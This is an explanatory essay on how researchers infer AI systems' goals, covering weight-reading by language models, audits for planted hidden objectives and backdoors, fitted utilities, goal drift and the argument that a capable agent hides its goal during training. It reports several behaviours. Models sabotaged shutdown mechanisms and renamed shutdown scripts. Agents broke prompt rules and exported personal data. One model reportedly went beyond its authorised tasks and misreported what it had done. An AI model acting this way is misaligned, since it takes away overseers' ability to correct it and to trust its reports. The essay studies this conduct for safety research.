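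The decoded plans became more accurate when the network had extra computing steps before its first move. Bush and colleagues also used the directions the probes had learned to write a different route into the activations, and the agent often followed it. This is better evidence than a successful probe alone, since a probe can pick up information the network never uses.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Certain channels represent moves in particular directions. Some weights extend a path forward from a box, and others extend a path backward from a marked square, until the two meet. When two paths compete, the network keeps the one with stronger activations, and it drops paths whose activations weaken. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activation strengths to a value function.

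A plan shows only which box the agent will push where on a given level, whereas a utility function would also rank results the agent isn't planning, such as solving the level in twice as many moves or leaving one box off its square. The path strengths come closest to a utility function because they rank alternatives, but they cover only routes on one board and, like action values, may mix a route's chance of success with the value of its result. The investigators knew from the rules of Sokoban, not from the network, that the boxes belong on the marked squares.

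### Language models that read weights

The experiments on game-playing agents relied on activations, but in November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a language model could infer what small networks do from their weights alone. They gave the weights as text to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could not run the networks or use other tools. It correctly named the games that four networks had learned to play: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

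In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test three times with Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Both named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the experimenters shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers had depended on the weights.

However, the prompt helped them considerably. Each network received a ten-by-ten board through several input channels, and the prompt labelled these channels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and so on (Ahmed, 2026, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*). A reader who knows which inputs are reward targets already knows much of what the training rewarded.

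With the labels, the first layer's weights can also be plotted as pictures. If a kind of object never appears on a square during training, the weights from the input for that object and square keep their small initial values. The plots therefore show where each kind of object appeared, and a person can make out Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra read more than these pictures by training networks on three new games, with the same labels, and asking about each network three times.

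| Game | Rules | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Moles appear in nine holes. The agent walks to one and hits it with the "do nothing" action. | The nine holes, the danger in some of them and the name of the game | How the agent hits a mole. Astra thought that stepping on one was enough. |
| Asteroid | The agent falls towards a moving spaceship that fires at it. | The descent past moving hazards to a moving target | That the ship fires the hazards. Astra called the game Frogger every time. |
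| Shooter | The agent stays in the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire at targets. | The firing, in one attempt out of three | That a missed shot can come back and hit the agent. In two attempts, Astra took the targets for things to catch. |

Astra got the layouts right, although it could not have seen these networks before. It was less accurate about what the actions do. In Whac-A-Mole, it mistook the hitting action, which is the agent's main way to earn points, for one that the agent avoids, because that action had the lowest bias (a constant that the network adds to an action's score).

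#### Which inputs matter and what they stand for

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports a replication without pictures of the board. The four networks, each with 13,586 weights, had learned Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The bytes have no spatial arrangement, and all four networks had the same 18 actions. Kundu told Claude Opus 5.5 that the network had learned an Atari 2600 game and described the format of its inputs and actions, but gave no list of games. The prompt also allowed Claude to answer that the network was untrained.

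Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified Pong and Freeway five times out of five, Breakout four times and Ms. Pac-Man never. This counted as reading three of the four games under a rule Kundu had fixed in advance. Claude recognised two untrained networks as untrained. When Kundu reordered the hidden units without changing what the networks computed, Claude still gave the right answer in six of eight attempts.

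Kundu distinguishes two steps in the successful answers, weight reading and recall. Claude first found the bytes with unusually large weights, and a separate calculation confirmed that these were the right ones. It then had to work out what those bytes represent. In Breakout, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position and byte 101 its vertical position. The weights don't contain this information, but Claude remembered it from published tables of what the bytes mean in many Atari games. With Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the important bytes but remembered no table that fitted. Its most common answer was Breakout, which it gave with little confidence.

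An observer of an agent with its own learned ontology could be in the same position as Claude with Ms. Pac-Man. The observer would see from the weights which quantities affect the agent's choices, but would have no published table to identify them.

Claude can also favor a familiar answer over evidence it has already found. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded their inputs and outputs to a common size, which happened to match the task LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu changed the size, Claude named a different benchmark that matched it in 21 of 28 attempts. The seven answers that mentioned unused inputs were all right, and the other 21 were all wrong.

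In another test, Kundu removed the parts of small language models that connect their activations to written characters. In all 15 runs, Claude multiplied weight matrices and located the part that copies earlier text. But it said every time that the model had learned English, even when the training text was Python code or romanised Japanese.

Ahmed separated structure from names even more directly, using image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of vehicles and animals. Ahmed moved the four vehicle classes to different outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together. It then interpreted them using the usual order of CIFAR-10's classes, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. For example, output 2 is usually "bird" but here stood for "airplane". Ahmed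 ran this test only once, but the result fits the pattern in Kundu's results.

#### A complete program without a goal

A reader needs remembered labels less when it is asked about a network's behaviour instead of a name. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) used networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games with two possible moves per player. Each network sees the opponent's last move and tracks earlier ones through its internal state. Crayton gave the weights to a DeepSeek language model and asked it to predict the network's moves in rounds one to four, after each of 15 short histories.

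The model got all 15 answers right in 34 of 36 replies. Guessing by coin toss would achieve this about once in 33,000 tries. In the other two replies, the model listed the right moves but shifted them by one place. It named the strategy correctly, for example as "tit-for-tat", in 30 of 36 replies. Crayton disguised some networks by reordering, rescaling and padding their hidden units, and the model still answered correctly in 13 of 15 replies about these. For networks with shuffled weights, the right response was to refuse, and the model did so all six times.

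In a harder task, the model had to write out the network's whole strategy as a *state machine*, a table that gives the move for each state and the next state after each possible opponent move. It succeeded in 62 of 66 replies, judged on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. Simple statistics of the weights could reveal the number of states but not distinguish tit-for-tat from some other strategies. A basic search that used only the networks' moves needed 256 queries to recover all eight test machines, although better methods of this kind exist.

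These results are excellent, but they concern policies, and the same policy can serve many goals. A player might use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to maximise its own long-run payoff or because it values treating others as they treat it. The DeepSeek model also did much worse when it had to judge a policy against a goal. When given networks that Crayton had altered to play badly, it found the first mistake in 5 of 18 replies and repaired the network in 4.

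A Breakout network that Astra designed by hand shows how little of a goal a complete program may contain. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, separately, to translate the network's weights into ordinary code without running it. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. They predict the column where the ball will land and move the paddle there. Breakout awards points for breaking bricks, but the network has no connection to the bricks. Someone who had only the program would say that it keeps the paddle under the ball, and would need to know the game to say that this serves to break bricks. Trained networks are usually far less tidy, but training could also produce a policy that ignores the rewarded object.

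*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set language models ten tasks that involved reading networks without running them. The tasks include naming a network's training environment and identifying the concept a model learned from extra training. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 and DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.47. The true scores may be higher, because runs that an automatic monitor flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. None of the tasks involves finding a utility function, and the designers would need to know the right answer to set such a task.

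### Finding objectives that developers planted

Developers can train a model to pursue a particular objective, withhold that objective from a second group, and then check the group's findings against it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, including by exploiting their errors. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing that it did so. The model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of separate habits.

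Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data and *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features come without names, so investigators label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

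Here, some of those texts were documents about reward models that the developers had invented. A feature that is active both in these documents and in a chocolate-filled recipe is good evidence that the two are connected. But the phrase "reward model bias" came from the documents, which the teams could search directly. Their success therefore doesn't show how much of the objective they could have recovered from the weights and activations alone.

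Later work has replaced the human teams with AI agents. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave an agent tools for chatting with the same kind of model, analysing data and inspecting features. The agent found the planted objective in 13% of investigations, and a system that combined the results of many parallel investigations found it in 42%. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) created a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Their investigating agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read its answers. Tools for inspecting internals sometimes helped, but tools that worked well by themselves often did not help the agent. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples.

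#### Audits from the weights alone

Some experiments withhold a model's behaviour and training data, so any success has to come from the weights. Kundu gave Claude three pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model had learned to answer a question correctly and the other to agree with whatever the user suggested. Claude correctly identified the sycophantic model in all six attempts, two for each pair, whereas Astra had failed all four of its attempts at a similar test.

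Claude looked for parts of the network that copy answer labels such as "B", reasoning that a sycophantic model has to repeat the user's suggestion. It could do this because Kundu had supplied the vocabulary and the table that links words to activations. Claude was right six times out of six, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because it relied on the same part of the network in both attempts on each pair, and a coin toss would get all three pairs right one time in eight. The "honest" models also did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Claude had therefore distinguished a model that copies the user from one that doesn't, and Kundu had already named the trait in the question.

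Goworek and colleagues hid the nature of the fault as well. They trained language models with 190 million weights to produce gibberish after a particular trigger word, and asked Astra which of two models someone had poisoned. Astra could read the weights but not run any code. It picked the right model in all ten attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison came only at the end, it was right in seven of ten, which could easily be luck. It never found the trigger or described the behaviour. In the easier case, it noticed that a few rarely used symbols showed signs of training and took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

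Astra also identified the more harmful of two sets of added weights in 23 of 32 cases. In each pair, one set made a model lie or run a scam, and the other gave it a harmless manner, such as talking as if to a child. Astra could not explain what the harmful weights did, and it did no better than chance when the harmful behaviour depended on a trigger. An auditor with only these results would know that a model was unusual but not what it would do.

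Training a language model specifically to read network weights can help. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one to read small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer had only about 2,000 parameters. The trained model predicted the outputs of unfamiliar networks with 99% accuracy when ordinary code combined the steps. When it had to compute a block of several operations in one pass, its accuracy did not rise above 45%, about what it could achieve by ignoring the block's weights.

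Kabra and colleagues trained another version to answer 17 questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons, with short answers from a fixed list. The networks it trained on had ten kinds of harmless defect but no *backdoors*, which are hidden rules that make a trigger produce an output of the attacker's choice. The researchers then turned its answers into a suspicion score and tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. For the simplest type of backdoor, a randomly chosen backdoored network scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time. For a mixture that included faint and deliberately disguised backdoors, it was 81%. A simple measure of the overall size of the weights did about as well as chance.

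At a setting that caught 94% of the simplest backdoors, the method also falsely flagged 20% of clean networks. Its fixed questions are about anomalies in the weights, so even a correct detection does not reveal the attacker's purpose. Kabra and colleagues found that it reacts to statistical traces of backdoors rather than to the mechanism itself, so it did worse on backdoors that use a different route through the network.

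### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers can ask a language model which outcomes it prefers and calculate a utility function from the answers, instead of searching the network for a goal. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as events in the world and changes in the AI system's own situation. They showed the model two at a time, asked it to choose one, and repeated the question with the order reversed.

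A model may give different answers on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome *x* as a random quantity with mean μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub>². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

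where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of ½. The model should choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time and A over C 98% of the time. If it actually chose A over C only 60% of the time, no means and variances could reproduce all three figures.

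One measure of coherence is how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices. Another is how often its preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1%. They also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of A or B, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. Under expected utility theory, the two should be equal, and they were closer in more capable models.

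Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and found that GPT-4o's answers implied large differences between countries. They also trained probes that could predict the utilities from activations, so the activations contain information about the rankings. The probes worked better in larger models. But the researchers had calculated the utilities from the model's answers about outcomes they had written in English, so the method cannot find preferences about outcomes they did not think to include.

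Fitting a utility function also requires assuming that the planner usually picks the outcome the system values more. If the planner did the reverse, every sign in the fitted function would be wrong. A language model's answers might also describe what a person or a helpful assistant would prefer, and have little to do with what the model pursues in other tasks.

#### Reordering, rewording and a third option

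The fitted utilities depend on how the method handles the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option, regardless of content, chooses A over B half the time across both orders, so the fit gives A and B the same utility. Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment, arguing that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by picking by position. That may be right for outcomes of similar value, but a model that had no evaluation of either outcome could answer the same way, and the fitted utilities would not distinguish the two cases.

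Mazeika and colleagues also reworded the questions, translated them into other languages and changed the labels of the options. Overall, the utilities changed little, which suggests that the rankings are not just noise. But all these versions still forced the model to pick one of two outcomes.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries but let GPT-4o say that it was indifferent. The differences between countries largely disappeared. In their wider tests of cultural values, the format of a question often changed a model's apparent preferences. A forced choice can turn a slight, unimportant tendency into a consistent ranking, just as someone who has to choose between two identical cups may always take the one on the right.

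Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did. They let models move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation, sometimes adding costs and rewards. Stated and observed preferences often agreed, though more in some models and conditions than in others. On a questionnaire about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, the same models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning.

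## Whether a prompt or instruction fixes a system's terminal goals

People usually assign a language model's goal in words. A developer writes a *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before any conversation, and users add their own requests. But a prompt is an input, like a camera image for a robot, and what the model does with it depends on the weights. Researchers may therefore still need to search the weights for a goal, even when the system prompt contains an instruction to maximize profit.

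### A prompt as an input

A model with weights θ has the policy

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s,p)$$

which gives the probability of action *a* in situation *s* with prompt *p*. A new prompt changes the activations but not θ. The weights determine how the model understands the words, how much they count compared with everything else in the situation, and what happens when they conflict with dispositions from training. In the extreme case, the probabilities are the same for every *p*. The developers could then write any goal into the prompt without affecting what the model does.

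Real models do respond to prompts, though not always as their developers would expect. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which the environment was due to shut down while one of thirteen models worked on a simple task. Some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though developers generally want the system prompt to take priority.

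Researchers can sometimes predict from a model's activations which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines cases in which a system prompt forbids something the user requests. Probes predicted the outcome with 93–97% balanced accuracy in three models, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, the system prompt and the user specified different output formats, and Llama-3.1-8B followed the user. When the researchers added a certain pattern to its activations, it used the format specified in the unchanged system prompt.

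### Three agents that make paperclips

Suppose that developers train three agents to run a machine in a small factory, always with the prompt "make paperclips". A supervisor counts the paperclips every evening and rewards the agent accordingly. The agents have different terminal goals:

- The *clip agent* wants there to be as many paperclips as possible.
- The *instruction agent* wants to carry out its current instruction, as it understands it.
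- The *approval agent* wants the supervisor to be pleased with it.

In training, all three run the machine all day, because this produces the most paperclips, carries out the instruction and pleases the supervisor. They therefore receive the same reward, but they would behave differently in new situations.

| New situation | Clip agent | Instruction agent | Approval agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt changes to "make staples" | Makes paperclips whenever it can get away with it | Makes staples | Makes staples |
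| The supervisor only looks at a counter, which the agent can alter | Makes paperclips | Makes paperclips | Alters the counter, if that is easier |
| The prompt is blank | Makes paperclips | Has nothing to carry out | Does whatever the supervisor likes, such as sweeping the floor |
| The supervisor leaves for good, and the prompt stays the same | Makes paperclips | Makes paperclips | Has no reason to go on |

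The clip agent's terminal goal resembles the prompt, but the agent would keep that goal if the prompt were blank. The instruction agent's terminal goal is to follow instructions, which the prompt "make paperclips" does not mention. The developers could add "always follow your instructions", but an agent that did not already follow instructions would have no reason to follow that one.

More varied training would help somewhat. If the developers also trained the agents to make staples and sweep the floor, the clip agent would get a low reward unless it concealed its preference. Training could still fail to favour the instruction agent over the approval agent. If the supervisor's impression determines the reward, the approval agent does better whenever it deceives the supervisor with little effort, but the instruction agent does better in those cases if the developers check the real output.

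### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

A superintelligence told to make people happy might drug everyone, even if it knew that they did not mean this, because knowing what people meant is different from wanting to do it. This is the usual answer to critics who find the example absurd on the grounds that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely understand the instruction. A genie that does not care what a person intended could understand their wish better than they do and still grant it in some other sense. Likewise, when the clip agent's prompt changes to "make staples", it can explain the instruction and predict the supervisor's disappointment, but this understanding is part of its world model, and its utility function counts only paperclips.

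Developers cannot simply leave the problem to a more intelligent successor. Telling an early system, "When you are clever enough to know what we really want, make that your goal," will work only if the system already acts on such instructions in roughly the sense its developers intend. If it does not, becoming more intelligent will not give it a reason to start following them.

This answer dates from a time when people often imagined programmers writing a utility function by hand, before the machine understood anything. Language models learn a lot about what people mean from ordinary text, and developers can use this knowledge in later training. In *constitutional AI*, for example, a model compares answers against a list of written principles, and its judgements help train a model that follows them.

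Instruction-following might therefore be the only terminal goal that developers need to instil. If a model reliably follows the intended meaning of any instruction, developers don't have to train it separately to value paperclips, staples or human happiness. The prompt would then be like the list **w** in an agent with successor features, short, readable and easy to replace. This is a strong reply, and it describes how people already use language models, but the terminal goal would be to follow the intended meaning, not the prompt itself. Developers would have to find out what that means in a particular model. Ordinary instructions reveal little about this, because many different rules for interpreting them would lead to the same behaviour.

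#### When an instruction is ambiguous

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems. When it requested the third, it was told that its next request would shut down the machine, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The experimenters counted it as compliant only if it made the next request immediately, and they ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

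| What the model knew in advance | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown might come and that it should allow it | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

In the second version, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it. In the non-compliant runs, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. An instruction agent could behave the same way, because the prompt gave instructions both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and did not rank them. OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when the prompt explicitly ranked the two instructions.

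Google DeepMind infers that these runs give little evidence of self-preservation as a terminal goal. A commenter replied that the model had still worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its task, and that the clearer instruction had merely outweighed this reasoning. The same reasoning could lead to other harmful actions that nobody thought to prohibit. One of the researchers agreed that the model might resist a shutdown to complete a particular task, but saw no evidence in these results of a general drive to survive.

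An agent that is unsure what an instruction means could also ask the user. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this as an advantage of systems that carry out limited tasks for a user instead of pursuing long-term goals on their own. The agent can ask before and during the task, but only if it notices that the situation is ambiguous.

#### When instructions conflict

A model may identify a conflict between its instructions when asked about it, but not mention it while performing a task. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) put two opposing roles in one system prompt, such as representing the buyer and the seller, without prioritizing either. They tested eight pairs of roles on five small and medium-sized models. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of replies when asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied, but stated that the roles were incompatible in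 only 22% of answers when they had to perform a task in both.

Another language model classified 45% of the answers as following one role and dropping the other, and 30% as compromises. About a third of the compromises still leaned towards one side. In the buyer and seller case, 48% of all answers followed only the buyer's role and 14% only the seller's. The prompt gave no reason to prefer the buyer, so the preference must have come from the models' training or from the particular tasks.

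Asking a model to be "both A and B" also led to different kinds of answers from describing the roles one after the other, and the difference was much larger than between simple paraphrases. An instruction-following goal would have to include some way of resolving conflicts between roles, and how these models resolve them seems to depend on details that the prompt's writer might consider irrelevant.

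#### When a key term stops applying

Suppose an office tells an agent to keep its paper files in alphabetical order, then scans them all and shreds the paper. The agent could do nothing, since no paper files remain. It could also sort the digital files, or print them and sort the printouts. A model that understands why people sort files would probably sort the digital ones or ask what to do, so the reply works well in ordinary cases like this one.

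The idea that a prompt fixes an agent's terminal goals is less convincing when the terms of the agent's goal stop applying. To follow a user's intended meaning, an agent needs some idea of what counts as a user, an instruction and an intention. Suppose the user dies and leaves behind a software copy that talks exactly as the user did. Or suppose the agent becomes so persuasive that it can make the user intend almost anything. The agent's instructions can't settle these cases, because it must first decide whose instructions count and which intentions are genuine. Its weights will lead it to some decision, but the developers may never have trained it on anything similar.

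### How assigned goals lose their influence

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal as it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in language models managing a fictional firm's investments. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. Each simulated quarter, the agent could trade shares. It also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

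One of their scores compares the share φ of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, with and without this pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{without}}-\phi_{\text{with}})$$

Arike and colleagues tested four models as investment agents under pressure from emails to abandon their assigned goal, using 20 random seeds for each setting. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it has a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. The emails caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly reinforce in training.

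In another test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily so that it could reduce emissions later. All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares after the switch, although it sometimes kept a few of the old ones.

The distance between the prompt and the agent's later decisions does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with an equally long message repeating one symbol, the models drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own with random strings, the models increasingly failed to pursue their goal. This suggests the models were continuing their earlier pattern of behaviour, though most of the relevant correlations were not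 statistically significant.

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 30 quarters of pressure. They then gave these models a record to continue in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

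Menon and colleagues also let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasoned before answering usually switched. An observer who read only the current system prompt would have been wrong about what some of these agents were doing.

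Drift in these experiments shows that an assigned goal is one influence on a fixed policy, and that a growing record of news, emails and past actions can outweigh it. It does not show that a terminal goal in the weights has changed, because the weights stayed the same throughout each run. The assigned goal may even vanish from the input. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats drift as distinct from a decline in accuracy. It warns that software that compresses an agent's earlier context to save space can silently erase part of it and so shift the agent's objective.

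#### System prompts against trained dispositions

If drift came only from long records and persistent emails, opposite goals should be about equally vulnerable. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* with three models that wrote software. Each agent had a rule in its system prompt and carried out twelve requests in a row. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, even for sensitive operations. In the other, it was to repeat the check every time. The code comments contained arguments against whichever rule the agent had, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

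GPT-5 mini at first followed the time-saving rule, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. It did not drift from the security rule in the same way. In a similar experiment on personal data, comments in favour of privacy made GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 much more likely to break a rule to keep the data identifiable. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and exported personal data despite a rule to anonymise it.

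These results suggest that training gave the models dispositions that affected how much weight they gave a rule in the prompt, but they do not show that security or privacy was a terminal goal. Some of the comments looked like orders from the company's lawyers, and an instruction agent might reasonably treat such a comment as a newer instruction with more authority. The comments for and against each rule were also worded differently, which could explain part of the asymmetry. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, in small programs that forced a choice between them.

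### What disobedience reveals

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it had become less likely to stop before a task was complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

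The model's terminal goal may have been to complete tasks, with or without permission. Alternatively, it may have assumed that anyone who assigns a task permits whatever the task requires. Or training that rewarded persistence may have left it with a habit of carrying on that served no goal. The inaccurate reports are evidence against a simple misunderstanding about permission, since a model that thought it had permission would have little reason to hide what it did. However, the inaccuracies could have been mistakes, or the result of training that rewarded reassuring reports. The published accounts do not establish which explanation is correct, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

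Like behaviour in general, disobedience is weak evidence of a terminal goal because it can have other causes. An agent may be unable to follow the instruction, as Saebo and colleagues suspected when agents broke a rule under no pressure and apparently without intending to. It may also have misunderstood the instruction, prioritised another, or repeated an earlier pattern. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them.

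An investigator can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If clearer wording ends the disobedience, as it did in the shutdown experiment, ambiguity was probably an important cause. If an agent disobeys many different instructions, including clear ones, and always brings about the same result, a separate goal becomes more plausible. Obedience is harder to interpret because an agent may obey only to avoid retraining.

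### When training can no longer shape the goal

Some argue that training cannot give very capable agents any particular terminal goal. Suppose the clip agent knows it is in training. If it makes paperclips when prompted for staples, it will get a low reward, and training will change it into an agent that may not care about paperclips. It therefore makes staples for now. An agent that wants something else, such as large prime numbers, has the same reason to make staples. If the two agents are equally capable, they get equal rewards, so training favours neither.

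To make this precise, divide the weights into a part *c*, which determines the agent's abilities, and a part *g*, which determines its terminal goal. Let *J*(*c*, *g*) be the expected reward in training. If every goal leads a capable agent to seek the highest reward, *J* no longer depends on *g*, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial g}=0$$

Gradient descent follows these slopes, so it keeps improving the agent's abilities but no longer pushes its goal in any direction. The agent may not keep its original goal, however, because training may still find a better way of organising the whole network, and the new arrangement may store a goal elsewhere and in another form. On this view, an early system that wants roughly what its developers intend could become a more capable one with an almost arbitrary goal, without anything unusual appearing in its rewards.

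The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that a network divides neatly into *c* and *g*. Real networks do not, so updates that improve an agent's abilities may also affect its goal. The second is that the agent cares about what happens after training. An agent that cares only about its current task gains nothing by protecting its goal from later changes. The third is that the clip agent and the instruction agent receive exactly equal rewards. The clip agent has to work out repeatedly that making staples will protect its interest in paperclips, and it will sometimes make a mistake, while the instruction agent just makes staples. If the instruction agent receives even a slightly higher reward on average as a result, the slope is not zero.

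Another objection is that training tends to favour compact solutions. If a solution needs fewer weights to have particular values, the remaining weights can vary freely, so more settings of the network implement it. Suppose, very roughly, that each weight has only two possible values. A solution that leaves ten more weights free then has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as many versions, and a search among equally good solutions is much more likely to find one. The instruction agent may have this advantage because both agents must understand instructions to score well, but the clip agent also needs an additional goal and a plan for hiding it.

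This makes an arbitrary goal less likely, but it does not ensure that the system will have the goal the developers intended. "Get a high reward" may be as compact as "do what the user means", and it leads to a high reward just as directly. It is also unclear how strongly training favours compact solutions. Gradient descent seems to favour broad regions in which small changes to the weights hardly affect the score, and a large collection of habits might occupy such a region just as well as a planner with a single goal.

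A compact network might store a procedure that produces different goals in different situations, rather than a finished goal, just as someone who likes winning tries to give checkmate in chess and to score in football. The prompt is part of the situation, so it could then help select what the agent pursues, but the procedure that turned its words into a goal would still be in the weights.

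## What happens to a goal when the agent's ontology changes

A goal can remain unchanged after training and still stop applying to anything if the agent abandons the concepts that define the goal. The standard example is the diamond maximizer, an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an Arbital article, uses diamond because its definition looks exact, namely carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers don't have to specify anything as complicated as human happiness, and the article assumes they have unlimited computing power, but it still lists how to program the agent as an open problem.

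### Two things the designers may not know

The designers may not know what the world ultimately consists of, which Arbital calls the problem of *unknown substrate*. A carbon atom's nucleus has six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. The designers may also not know how the agent represents the world, which is the problem of *unknown representation*. They could then have a perfect definition of diamond and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's world model.

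Either problem can occur alone. Designers who write every symbol of the world model themselves know how it represents things, but their physics may be wrong. If they know all of physics but train a neural network, they don't know how the network represents things. Anyone who looks for a concept inside a present-day network has this second problem too. It is likely to come up first, since an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

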